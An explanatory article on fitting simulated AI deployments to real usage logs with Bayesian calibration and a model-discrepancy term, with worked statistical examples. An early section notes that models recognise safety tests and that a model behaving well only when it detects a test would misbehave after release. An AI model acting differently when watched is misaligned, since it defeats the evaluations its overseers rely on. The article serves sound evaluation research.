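# Fitting simulated AI deployment environments to real usage logs, and when a model-discrepancy term is needed

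## What does it mean to fit a simulated deployment to real logs?

A simulated deployment is a program that imitates the conditions in which people will use an AI model. It supplies the conversations, users or software tools, and developers record how the model responds. Many such programs have settings that developers cannot measure directly, such as how many wrong answers a user tolerates before leaving or how often a search tool breaks. Developers can fit these settings by adjusting them until the simulation's output resembles the logs, which are stored records of how people used an earlier model.

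Statisticians call this adjustment calibration, and it is older than language models. MUCM's *Definition of Term*, a glossary page from a British research project on uncertainty in simulators, gives the example of a pollutant. Modellers measure how much of it reaches a few places, adjust the uncertain inputs of their model until it reproduces those measurements, and use the best-fitting inputs to predict how much reaches everywhere else. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O’Hagan called the usual approach ad hoc. They proposed a method whose predictions account for the remaining uncertainty about the inputs and which tries to correct for the model's inadequacy. They illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk.

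### Why developers simulate a release

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Conventional safety tests estimate this poorly because their designers choose prompts for difficulty. For example, OpenAI drew the hard-prompt tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, from conversations that the company's existing models had handled badly. OpenAI notes there that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

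Models can also recognise many tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test suite as tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass such suites and misbehave in real use.

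OpenAI now uses simulation in its release decisions. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the rarest failures that simulation can catch occur about once in 200,000 messages, and the company keeps adversarial testing for anything rarer.

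### Replayed conversations, simulated users, simulated tools

A replay simulation reuses real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's version, called Deployment Simulation. They randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with a deployed model and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The candidate model for release then writes the next response. Language-model graders label whether each response shows a given misbehaviour, and the share of flagged responses is the forecast of the misbehaviour's rate after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the result with the forecast.

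The replay stops after one response, so the candidate never gets a reply. With a simulated user, a language model or a statistical model plays the human side, and the conversation can go wherever the candidate takes it. Simulated users write the user's messages and also rate the model afterwards, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In the benchmark τ-bench, a standard example, a language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as changing a flight. The agent under test talks to this customer and uses tools to look up or change records. At the end, an automatic check compares the state of the database with the expected one.

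Some builders only prompt a language model to act as a user, while others train one on logs. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the usual training method, in which the simulator learns the probability of the next user message given the conversation so far. This training reproduces typical user behaviour but gives the designer little control over what a particular simulated user wants. Neither approach guarantees realism, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users were more cooperative than people.

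Simulated tools become necessary when the candidate is an agent that edits files, searches the web or sends network requests. What a tool returns depends on things outside the conversation, such as the contents of a code repository at the time. Developers often cannot reconstruct that state. They also cannot safely run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' replies. They gave it the tool results from the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A single agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, so small errors in the replies have many chances to affect the outcome.

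Developers can combine these methods. For example, the simulation of Codex traffic replays real tasks with simulated tools. For calibration, the most important difference between the methods is how much they leave the developer to choose. A plain replay uses messages that real users wrote, so it already reflects their patience and purposes. With a simulated user, the developer has to specify both.

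### Conditions in the logs and settings outside them

The statistical literature distinguishes two kinds of simulator input. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) defines input variables, called control inputs here and written x, as conditions that people can control or measure in the real system. Calibration parameters, written θ, affect the system's behaviour, but nobody can control or measure them directly. *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, Vaidyanathan's university slides on the 2001 paper, uses the example of a new drug. The experimenters know the dose and the time of each blood sample, so these are control inputs. They do not know the rates at which the drug moves between compartments of the body, so they adjust those rates until the model reproduces the concentrations in the samples.

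For a simulated deployment, the control inputs include the turn number, the task type, the tool the model called and the date, all of which appear in an ordinary log. The calibration parameters are less familiar.

User patience is the clearest example. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. It describes a customer's willingness to continue as a latent quantity that declines during the conversation, and the only visible sign may be that the customer stops replying. In τ-bench, the simulated user ends the conversation only when it has reached its goal. This amounts to choosing a θ with infinite patience, even if nobody thought of it as a choice.

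The mix of users' hidden intentions is another parameter. A locksmith, a novelist and a burglar can all type the same question about a lock, and the log will show the same text for each. Researchers usually have to infer intentions. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), for example, used a language model to label users' intents in existing chat logs. If a simulation makes one user in a thousand a burglar, its designers need a reason for choosing that proportion.

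Simulated users may have finer settings too. In *COMPASS* (2025), a benchmark for agents that must satisfy a user's constraints, each simulated user is slow, medium or fast to disclose those constraints, with equal probability. At each turn, a slow user reveals a new constraint with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a fast user with one between 0.8 and 1. The designers chose these numbers, but a developer with logs could instead tune them until simulated users disclosed constraints at the pace of real ones.

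Some tool failures also go unmarked in the logs. An error message from a service appears in the log, but when a search returns last month's page without warning, the entry looks like any other. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so the rate of these failures matters for safety forecasts.

### How data change a belief about θ

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is Bayesian, meaning it represents knowledge of θ as a probability distribution and updates that distribution using data. For example, suppose a user who has just received a wrong answer leaves with probability θ, and that θ is either 0.2 or 0.3.

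The prior is the developer's belief about θ before looking at the logs. For example, experience with an older product might make θ = 0.2 four times as credible as θ = 0.3.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each value of θ. If 30 out of 100 such users left, the data are about 17 times as probable under θ = 0.3 as under θ = 0.2. These probabilities come from the simulator. In this example a one-line rule stands in for it, so the probabilities are only as accurate as that rule.

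The posterior is the belief that results. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

In the example, the odds are 17 to 4 in favour of 0.3, a probability of about 81%. A realistic θ can take any value in a range, and there are often several parameters. The prior and posterior then become curves or surfaces, but the multiplication is the same.

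### What a log holds

Even a large usage log records only the behaviour of one deployed model and of the people reacting to it. A user's third message responds to the model's second reply, so a model with better second replies would have received different third messages. For the same reason, an estimate of users' patience from such a log measures how patient they were with that particular model.

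Logs also cover only part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of the GPT-5 series, all from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API traffic, Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. They say their rates are most representative of this filtered traffic. People may well have a reason for switching to a temporary chat before asking a question, and a mix of intentions fitted to the remaining logs would miss it.

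Outside researchers have less to work with. The public WildChat collection contains chats from 2023 and 2024, gathered by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that these volunteered chats may not represent more sensitive uses, and that people's habits have changed since.

The labels are a further step away from the events, because logs don't record whether, for example, the model deceived the user. In the OpenAI study, a GPT-5 grader supplied every misbehaviour label and labelled only the last response in each conversation. The published rates therefore measure how often the grader flagged a response. Using the same grader for simulated and real responses partly solves this problem, provided it errs equally often on both.

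Most logs also don't record what happened to the user afterwards, so a satisfied user and a disgusted one can both appear as a conversation that ends at turn six. Chen's logs are unusual because they include verified payments, which ended 793 of the 2,790 conversations.

### What the fit is for

How much a wrong θ matters depends on what kind of parameter it is. Li and Xiong distinguish physical parameters, which have a scientific meaning in the real system, from tuning parameters, which exist only in the model. Climate sensitivity is a physical parameter, and climatologists would want to know its value even if they never ran another simulation. O'Hagan (2014) remarks in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that modellers adjust tuning parameters to make the model fit better and have no real interest in their true values.

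The distinction between physical and tuning parameters also applies to simulated chatbot users, although "physical" is an odd word for people's habits. The share of users with harmful intentions is a fact about the world that a safety team would use in planning. The sampling temperature of the language model that plays the user, which controls how random its wording is, corresponds to nothing in a real user. It has no true value to find, so a temperature of 1.3 is acceptable if it makes the transcripts look right.

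Some parameters fall between the two. In one of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator has a parameter for exponential cooling, but the real cooling is not exponential, so O'Hagan has to define the parameter's "true" value from the slope of the real curve at one chosen point. The patience parameter has the same problem. Real people do not leave with a fixed probability after every wrong answer, since the tenth probably annoys them more than the first. Before anyone can call an estimate of θ biased, they have to say which feature of real behaviour it should equal, such as the share of users who give up after the first wrong answer.

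O'Hagan lists three aims for a fit. The first is to learn a physical parameter, such as the share of harmful users. The second is to predict reality within the range and context of the observations, as when a developer forecasts next week's misbehaviour for the same model on the same kinds of task. The third is to predict outside that range, such as for longer conversations than any in the logs, a new tool or a new model. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) note in *Learning about Physical Parameters* that calibration usually aims at better prediction. Within the observed range, a simulator with a wrong parameter value can still predict well. O'Hagan considers the simulator's own error easy to deal with within that range, but hugely important for the other two aims.

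A release forecast always extrapolates beyond the logs, because they contain no data from the candidate model. Replay requires less extrapolation because it reuses real user messages. A simulated user that must react to the candidate's own answers requires more, and its patience setting has to hold for a model that no real user has tried.

Suppose that ten of the 30 users in 100 who left after a wrong answer had been called away from their desks. In a simulator where impatience is the only reason to leave, θ has to account for all thirty. The fit therefore favours 0.3, although only about a fifth of the users gave up, and ten times as many logs in the same proportions would leave little uncertainty about that value. Kennedy and O'Hagan add a separate term for the simulator's own error, so that θ need not account for the other ten. But the logs don't record why users left, so they can't show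 which ten departures belong to the new term. When does fitting a simulator to logs give a wrong parameter, and does an explicit error term correct it?

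## How does the Kennedy-O'Hagan method work?

Kennedy and O’Hagan write each real observation as the simulator's output plus two errors. One error changes smoothly with the conditions and the other is random:

yᵢ = ρ f(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + eᵢ

Suppose that every user in a simulator has the same probability θ of leaving after a wrong answer, at every turn. Then xᵢ is a turn number, and yᵢ is the percentage of real users who left after a wrong answer at that turn. The simulator's output, f(xᵢ, θ), is θ as a percentage. Real users probably lose patience as a conversation continues, so no single θ matches the logs at every turn. The discrepancy δ(xᵢ) is the gap that remains at turn xᵢ with the best θ. The noise eᵢ has mean zero and variance λ, and is independent across turns.

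The factor ρ rescales the simulator's output. A simulator may get the general pattern right but vary too much, in which case ρ is below 1, or too little, in which case ρ is above 1 (Higgins, Burge and colleagues, 2005, *Statistical Estimation and Characterisation Techniques for Use during Accident Response (SECTAR)*). Most later papers leave ρ out, effectively setting it to 1, according to Sung and Tuo in *A review on computer model calibration*. The patience simulator needs ρ set to 1 because its output is θ itself, and the logs could otherwise determine only the product of ρ and θ.

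Kennedy and O’Hagan separate six sources of uncertainty in a simulator's predictions:

- Parameter uncertainty: nobody knows θ.
- Model inadequacy: the simulator would be wrong on average even with the right θ.
- Residual variability: the real process can give different results under the same conditions. Two groups of users at turn three will not leave at exactly the same rate.
- Parametric variability: some conditions vary in the situation that the forecast is for. A forecast for next month has to cover a mixture of short and long conversations.
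- Observation error: the record may be wrong, as when a log counts a dropped connection as a departure.
- Code uncertainty: nobody knows what the simulator will produce at settings they have not run.

In the equation, δ represents model inadequacy, and e combines residual variability with observation error. The developer accounts for parametric variability only at the end, by averaging predictions over the conditions that vary. Code uncertainty disappears if the simulator is fast enough to run at every setting of interest.

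### A probability distribution for a curve

A Bayesian calculation needs a prior for everything unknown. The prior for θ is a distribution over numbers, but δ is a function, with a value at every x. Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process as its prior. O'Hagan's *Uncertainty in Computer Models* defines a Gaussian process as a probability distribution for a function, where the value at any single x has a normal distribution and the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution.

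To specify a joint normal distribution, it is enough to give the mean of each quantity and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. A Gaussian process therefore needs a mean function and a covariance function. The mean function is the best guess of the curve before any data arrive. For δ this might be zero at every turn. A common choice of covariance function is

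c(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / ℓ²)

The variance σ² controls how far the curve is likely to stray from its mean, and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly it wiggles. If σ is 2 percentage points and ℓ is 3 turns, the values of δ at turns 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.89. The correlation is 0.64 between turns 2 and 4, and practically zero between turns 2 and 12.

These correlations determine how learning one value of the curve changes the estimates of the others. If a developer learned that δ was exactly 3 points at turn 2, the expected value at turn 3 would rise from 0 to 0.89 × 3, or about 2.7 points, and the standard deviation there would fall from 2 points to 0.9. At turn 12, the expected value would still be 0 and the standard deviation 2.

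The formula assumes that the curve is equally smooth everywhere. O'Hagan warns that a Gaussian process may fit badly where a function jumps or behaves differently in different regions. A usage limit that cuts people off at turn ten would produce such a jump. The formula also needs a distance between conditions. Turn numbers already have one, but for task types a developer would have to decide how similar a coding question is to a request for a poem.

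### Emulators

Fitting θ requires the simulator's output at many values of θ. Getting these outputs takes almost no computing time for the one-line patience rule, but it can take far longer for other simulators. Wilkinson's *Bayesian Calibration of Expensive Multivariate Computer Experiments* describes a climate model that took about two weeks of computer time per run. The researchers had 47 runs to learn two parameters from.

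Kennedy and O'Hagan's solution is a second Gaussian process, which models the simulator itself. The output f(x, θ) is unknown at untried settings, so they give it a prior and update that prior with the completed runs. Statisticians call the result an emulator. If the simulator is deterministic, the emulator reproduces every completed run exactly. Between runs, it gives a prediction with a standard deviation that measures code uncertainty and grows with the distance from the nearest run.

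The emulator's accuracy depends on which input values are used for the simulator runs. O'Hagan recommends spreading the runs over the whole region of interest, for example with a Latin hypercube. This design divides the range of each input into as many slices as there are runs and places one run in each slice. Many such designs exist, so O'Hagan suggests generating 100 at random and keeping the one whose closest pair of points is farthest apart.

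A language model playing a user will usually write something different each time, even with the same settings. Baker, Barbillon and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models*, handle such simulators by adding a variance for their randomness. The emulator then estimates the average output and no longer has to match each run exactly. The developer also has to divide a limited number of runs between repeating the same settings, which shows how random the output is, and trying new ones. Baker and colleagues add that the amount of randomness often differs between settings, which requires a more complex emulator.

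### The calculation, step by step

1. Choose a design of values for x and θ, and run the simulator at each.
2. Fit the emulator to the runs.
3. Pick a candidate value of θ. Subtract the emulator's predictions at that θ from the real observations, which leaves a list of residuals, r.
4. Calculate how probable those residuals are, given what the prior allows for δ and the noise. This is the likelihood of the candidate θ.
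5. Multiply the likelihood by the prior for θ, and repeat for other candidates until the shape of the posterior is clear.
6. To predict reality at a new x, add the simulator's output there to the value of δ that the residuals imply, and average over the posterior for θ.

The likelihood in step 4 is where the method differs from an ordinary fit. With ρ set to 1 and δ having a mean of zero, it is

p(y | θ) ∝ |V|^(−1/2) exp(−½ rᵀ V⁻¹ r)

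Here V is the covariance matrix of the residuals and |V| is its determinant. An ordinary fit assumes independent errors, so its V has the noise variance λ down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Kennedy and O'Hagan add the covariance matrix of δ to this V. If there is an emulator, V also includes its remaining uncertainty.

Step 5 usually relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a distribution that is too hard to calculate directly. In the version in Gramacy's (2020) textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity*, the program repeatedly proposes a random move from the current θ to a new one. It always accepts a more probable value, and accepts a less probable one less often the further its probability falls below that of the current value. After many steps, the distribution of visited values approximates the posterior.

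### What each extra observation adds

A small example shows what the extra covariance does. As before, σ is 2 points and ℓ is 3 turns. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, which is about the sampling error for 2,100 users when 30% of them leave. If the logs show exactly 30% leaving at turn 2 and again at turn 3, how strongly do these two observations favour θ = 30% over θ = 27%?

Both residuals are zero at θ = 30% and 3 points at θ = 27%. Without δ, each residual has a variance of 1, so rᵀV⁻¹r at 27% is 3² + 3² = 18. The likelihood is therefore exp(18/2) = exp(9), or about 8,100, times higher at 30% than at 27%.

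With δ, each residual has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The two residuals also have a covariance of 4 × 0.89, or about 3.6, because the simulator's errors at turns 2 and 3 are probably similar. For two equal residuals, rᵀV⁻¹r is 2r² divided by the sum of the variance and the covariance. This gives 18 / 8.6, or about 2.1, and the odds in favour of 30% are only 2.9 to 1. If the same two percentages had come from turns 2 and 12, the covariance would be almost zero and the odds would be 6 to 1.

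The posterior standard deviation of θ follows from the same matrices, assuming a prior that is flat over the relevant range:

| Observations | Without δ | With δ |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Turns 2 and 3 | 0.71 | 2.07 |
| Turns 2, 3 and 4 | 0.58 | 1.94 |
| Turns 2 and 12 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| Turns 2 and 3, with 100 times as many users | 0.07 | 1.95 |

With the discrepancy term δ in the model, the observation at turn 3 adds little to the one at turn 2, since both probably contain the same error. Adding users helps even less, because a larger sample reduces the noise but doesn't change δ. An observation from much later in the conversation helps more than either.

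In the same example, if θ is 27%, the residuals imply that δ is about 2.1 points at turn 4, so the method predicts that 29.1% of users will leave at that turn. If θ is 30%, it predicts 30%. The two values of θ therefore give similar forecasts close to the data. By turn 12, the estimate of δ has returned to zero, and the forecasts are 27% and 30%. Far from the data, the method relies on the simulator and the posterior distribution of θ.

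These numbers were calculated with assumed values of σ, ℓ and the noise variance. In practice, the analyst has to choose these values or estimate them from the data, and the answer for θ depends on them. If σ were 0.2 points instead of 2, the results would be close to those without δ.

### Fitting in stages, and the cost

In a full Bayesian analysis, the variances and length scales would have priors too, and the program would infer them together with θ. As a shortcut, Kennedy and O'Hagan first estimated the emulator's covariance settings from the simulator runs alone and fixed them. They then used the real observations to estimate ρ, the noise variance and the covariance settings of δ, and fixed those too. Finally, they calculated the posterior for θ.

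The shortcut saves a great deal of computing but treats estimates as known values. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions omit the uncertainty in the estimates, and that the full analysis is often impractical.

Many later users separate the stages further. In Kennedy and O'Hagan's formulation, the real observations can still influence the emulator. According to Gramacy, Liu, Bayarri and Berger showed that this can pull the emulator away from the simulator it is meant to imitate. They proposed fitting the emulator to the simulator runs alone, then holding it fixed while inferring θ and δ, which they called modularization.

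Gramacy demonstrates a staged fit with a wiffle ball, a light plastic ball full of holes. Two statisticians dropped one from 21 heights, three times each, and timed the falls. The simulator is the school formula t = √(2h/g), which ignores air resistance, and θ is the acceleration due to gravity, g. Gramacy fits an emulator to 21 simulator runs with g between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, then, for each candidate g, fits a Gaussian process to the residuals and records the likelihood. The best value is 7.4, about a quarter below the real 9.8. Air resistance slows the ball, and a low g can account for much of this effect, even though δ was included to account for it.

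The slowest part of the computation is working with V, which has a row and a column for every real observation and, in the joint analysis, for every simulator run too. The time this takes grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so twice as many rows take eight times as long. The sampler repeats the work for each candidate θ. O'Hagan adds that the matrix can become numerically unstable when there are many runs.

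This rules out treating each conversation in a usage log as a separate observation. A matrix with a row and a column for each of the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study would have about 1.7 trillion entries. A developer could instead group the conversations, for example by turn number and task type, and use one percentage per group. Grouping loses little information if δ depends only on those conditions.

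The number of calibration parameters also affects the amount of computation. Higgins and colleagues' version calculates the posterior by numerical integration, so each additional parameter adds a dimension to the integral. With two unknown parameters and a fast simulator, their program could redraw its maps within minutes of receiving new measurements.

### The Tomsk accident

On 6 April 1993 an explosion at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia released radioactive material. That September, according to Higgins and colleagues, scientists surveyed the area by helicopter and measured how much ruthenium-106 had settled on the ground. Kennedy and O’Hagan used 695 of these measurements. Their simulator was a Gaussian plume model, a simple formula for how the wind carries a release and how much of it lands where. (It shares only the name of the bell curve with a Gaussian process.)

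The control inputs were the distance downwind of the plant and the distance from the centre line of the plume. The two unknown calibration parameters were the total amount released and the deposition velocity, which describes how fast the material settles. Kennedy and O'Hagan worked with the logarithms of both and took the prior means from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board. They set the prior variances to 5, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about nine in either quantity. The formula runs almost instantly, so they needed no emulator and used a Gaussian process only for δ.

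They fitted the model to 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the measurements and predicted the others. For comparison, they also tried the usual approach, which picks the parameter values with the smallest squared error and uses the plume formula with no correction. A further comparison ignored the simulator and interpolated between the measurements with a Gaussian process. O'Hagan gives the typical prediction errors of the two approaches that used the plume formula. They are on a logarithmic scale, and the brackets convert them to multiplicative errors:

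| Measurements used | Calibration with δ | Best-fitting plume alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 (1.63) | 0.82 (2.27) |
| 15 | 0.41 (1.51) | 0.79 (2.20) |
| 20 | 0.37 (1.45) | 0.76 (2.14) |
| 25 | 0.38 (1.46) | 0.66 (1.93) |

Calibration with δ predicted better from ten measurements than the plume formula alone did from 25. Higgins and colleagues report that the formula's plume was narrower than the real one even after experts had adjusted the parameters. This kind of error suits the method because it changes gradually from place to place, so a few measurements can reveal much of it.

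Higgins and colleagues later ran another trial on the Tomsk data, with Kennedy and O'Hagan applying their own method, and the advantage almost disappeared. The trial compared the method with a standard plume formula whose release size had been adjusted to fit the same small samples. Calibration with δ did slightly better at the edge of the plume and slightly worse in the middle. The edge result is less certain because the readings there were below the detector's limit and the researchers had to give them all the same nominal value.

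Higgins and colleagues attribute the poor results in the middle mainly to the use of logarithms. On a log scale, predicting twice the true amount counts as the same error everywhere, so the many low readings at the edge strongly influence the fit. In ordinary units, the heavily contaminated middle matters most. They also say improvement is hard to show at Tomsk because the simple formula describes this accident unusually well. The large gains in the table therefore depend partly on measuring errors as ratios. That may be the right measure for rare misbehaviour, since a rise from one case in 100,000 messages to two is tiny in absolute terms but doubles the number of incidents.

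### The "true" value of θ

θ appears in the equation as though it had one correct value, but it is not obvious what that value is when the simulator is wrong. The Tomsk accident released a definite amount of ruthenium, but the plume formula might predict best with a different amount.

Kennedy and O'Hagan's "true" θ is a best-fitting value, like the slope of a straight line drawn through points that do not quite lie on a line. Wilkinson, who builds on their approach, says that it is best only in the sense of representing the data most accurately under the assumed structure of the errors. The best value can therefore change if the assumptions about δ change. It also need not be the value with the smallest δ. Gramacy stresses that the method looks for the combination of θ and δ that best explains the data, which may pair a large correction with a θ that moves the simulator further from reality.

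Wilkinson gives the example of viscosity in a simulator of ocean currents. Scientists can measure the viscosity of water in a laboratory, but the simulator may predict worse with the measured value than with a calibrated one. According to *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice*, discussants of the 2001 paper questioned whether a biased simulator can estimate physically meaningful constants at all.

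This also affects the prior. Wilkinson advises telling experts that the parameter may not be the physical quantity that shares its name. If a developer asks a support team what share of users give up after a wrong answer, the team will estimate the share who actually give up. That estimate may be too low as a prior for θ, which may also have to account for users who were called away.

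## What goes wrong when the discrepancy term is left out?

Without δ, the Kennedy-O'Hagan equation describes reality as the simulator's output plus random noise, and fitting θ becomes an ordinary regression. O’Hagan shows what happens then with an imaginary machine that turns effort, x, into work. An ideal machine would produce βx, where β is the rate at which effort becomes work and has a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some of its work to friction, and loses a larger share the harder it runs. Its output is

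0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, for example, the real system produces 2.17 units of work instead of the 2.6 it would produce without friction. The simulator leaves out friction and predicts βx, where x is the effort. β still has a clear true value of 0.65, because friction disappears at very low effort and the real curve starts with that slope.

O'Hagan fitted β to noisy observations of the real machine, spread evenly over one of three ranges of effort. The table gives his estimates, with posterior standard deviations in brackets:

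| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data shrink the standard deviation but do not bring the estimate to 0.65. Between efforts of 2 and 6, the true value is already five standard deviations away with 11 observations, and 17 away with 91. The lowest range does best because friction matters least there. One of its estimates, 0.656, is almost right, but only by chance, and more data from the same range would pull it down towards 0.605. (Integrating the curves gives 0.566 for the middle range, so O'Hagan's 0.565 is very slightly low.)

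A plot of the fit would show little sign of the problem. Between 0.1 and 4, the fitted line, with a slope of 0.566, stays within 0.1 units of work of the real curve, whereas the line with the true slope is off by 0.43 at the top of the range. O'Hagan remarks that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature.

The wrong β can even predict better than the right one. At an effort of 6, just outside the middle range, the fitted line gives 3.4 and the true β gives 3.9, while the real machine produces 3.0. But it is still unsafe to extrapolate from the fitted line. At an effort of 20, it predicts 11.3 units of work, while the machine produces 6.5. O'Hagan explains in a later version of the slides, *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), that extrapolation fails because the best-fitting value differs across the range.

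His other example is an object that heats up and then cools, simulated with two parameters, a heating rate and a cooling rate. The simulator has the right form at the start, when the true heating rate is 10, but it models the cooling incorrectly. Fitted to 91 early observations, taken between times 0.1 and 1, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, but the real peak is 12.2 at time 2.2. Fitting it to observations from times 0.4 to 4, which include the peak, gives a cooling rate of 0.401, close to the true 0.413. But the error in how it models cooling distorts the estimated heating rate, which comes out at 12.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.2.

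### How the error gets into θ

Tuo and Wu (2015), in *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models*, prove that least squares converges to the value of θ that minimises the average squared gap between the simulator and the real process. The proof assumes that this best-fitting value is unique, but not that the simulator is right. If the simulator is right, the best-fitting value is the true one. Maximum-likelihood fits behave similarly. Shalizi, reviewing a monograph on misspecified models, explains that the most one can ask of them is convergence to the best approximation to the truth. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020) calls such values "pseudo-true". It warns that the reported uncertainty describes confidence in the pseudo-true value and doesn't show where the true value lies.

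A short derivation shows how far apart the two values are. Write θ₀ for the true value and θ* for the best-fitting one. Reality, apart from noise, is f(x, θ₀) + δ(x), so with unlimited data the fit minimises

∫ [f(x, θ₀) + δ(x) − f(x, θ)]² dx

Let s(x) be the simulator's sensitivity, meaning its derivative with respect to θ. Close to θ₀, changing the parameter changes the output by roughly (θ − θ₀)s(x), and the expression in square brackets becomes δ(x) − (θ − θ₀)s(x). At the minimum, the derivative of the integral with respect to θ is zero:

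∫ s(x) [δ(x) − (θ* − θ₀) s(x)] dx = 0

Rearranging gives the bias:

θ* − θ₀ ≈ ∫ s(x) δ(x) dx / ∫ s(x)² dx

Both integrals run over the conditions in the data, giving more weight to those with more observations. For the machine, s(x) is x, and δ(x) is the work lost to friction, −0.0325x² / (1 + 0.05x). Over the range from 2 to 6, the formula gives −8.39 / 69.3, or −0.121, which lowers β from 0.65 to 0.529. The result is exact here because the simulator is linear in β.

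The numerator is large when δ and s have similar shapes, so a discrepancy biases θ only to the extent that it resembles the effect of changing θ. Friction and a smaller β both lower the machine's output more at high effort than at low effort. Over the range from 0.1 to 4, the change in β absorbs about 95% of the squared discrepancy, so little of it is visible in the plot.

*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) gives an example of a wrong estimate that leaves no visible misfit. The real measurements scatter around θ, but the simulator adds a fixed offset to everything it produces. Setting θ too low by the amount of the offset makes the simulated data match the real data perfectly. The estimate is then wrong by the whole offset, and no amount of data of this kind could reveal the error.

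A visibly poor fit can also give the right parameter. Suppose the patience simulator is 3 points too low at early turns and 3 points too high at later ones. If the logs hold equal numbers of users at early and later turns, the errors cancel in the numerator and θ equals the true average. A tuned simulation's match to the logs is therefore a bad guide to whether its settings are correct.

### Errors that move between parameters

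With several parameters, s(x) becomes a list of sensitivities, and the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix:

θ* − θ₀ ≈ [∫ s(x) s(x)ᵀ dx]⁻¹ ∫ s(x) δ(x) dx

Cutler and Vallisneri (2007), in *LISA detections of massive black hole inspirals*, derived this version for gravitational-wave signals, whose parameters include the masses of the merging black holes. The inverse matrix links the parameters, so an error in the model can bias the estimate of a parameter unrelated to that error.

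In *When precision exceeds fidelity*, Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced one such case in astronomy. They estimated the mass of a galaxy's central black hole from the motion of the gas around it, using five versions of a simulator that each described the galaxy's stars differently. All five assumed that the gas's brightness falls off exponentially from the centre. The researchers let the brightness take a more flexible form, measured how much this changed the simulator's output, and used the bias formula to convert that change into an error in the estimated mass.

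In their lower-resolution data, the assumption about brightness made the black hole seem 22% to 66% too heavy in the three versions that inferred the distribution of stars from the gas motion. They caution that the correction behind the largest figure may be unreliable. The error was below 0.3% in the two versions that took the distribution from images. In the three affected versions, the fit adjusted the distribution of stars to make up for the wrong brightness. At low resolution, extra stars near the centre affect the gas in almost the same way as a heavier black hole, so the adjustment also changed the black hole's estimated mass.

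Developers often tune a simulated user by matching summaries, such as the average conversation length, instead of individual records. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments* (Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2014) gives a version of the formula for this kind of fitting. It multiplies the simulator's error in each summary by a measure of how strongly that summary affects the parameter estimate.

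A study of door-to-door charity collections used a model in which households feel social pressure if they give less than $10, so the number of gifts of exactly $10 strongly influenced its estimate of social pressure. But some people may give $10 because they have a ten-dollar note. If so, the estimate is too high, because social pressure is the model's only explanation for those gifts. Similarly, if impatience is the only reason a simulated user can leave, the estimate of impatience will be too high when real users also leave for other reasons.

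All these formulas assume the error is small enough that the simulator's output changes roughly linearly with θ. To check larger errors, Andrews and colleagues recommend changing the assumption and refitting.

### Why large logs make it worse

The sample size does not appear in the bias formula. It does appear in the standard error, which for least squares is

√[λ / (n × average of s(x)²)]

where λ is the noise variance and n the number of observations. Four times as much data halves the standard error and leaves the bias unchanged. For the machine running at efforts between 0.1 and 2, where the bias is −0.045, the two are equal at about 20 observations. Beyond that, the simulator's own error is the larger problem. Tuo and Wu show that a discrepancy also adds some scatter to the estimate when the conditions are a random sample, but the scatter shrinks with more data too.

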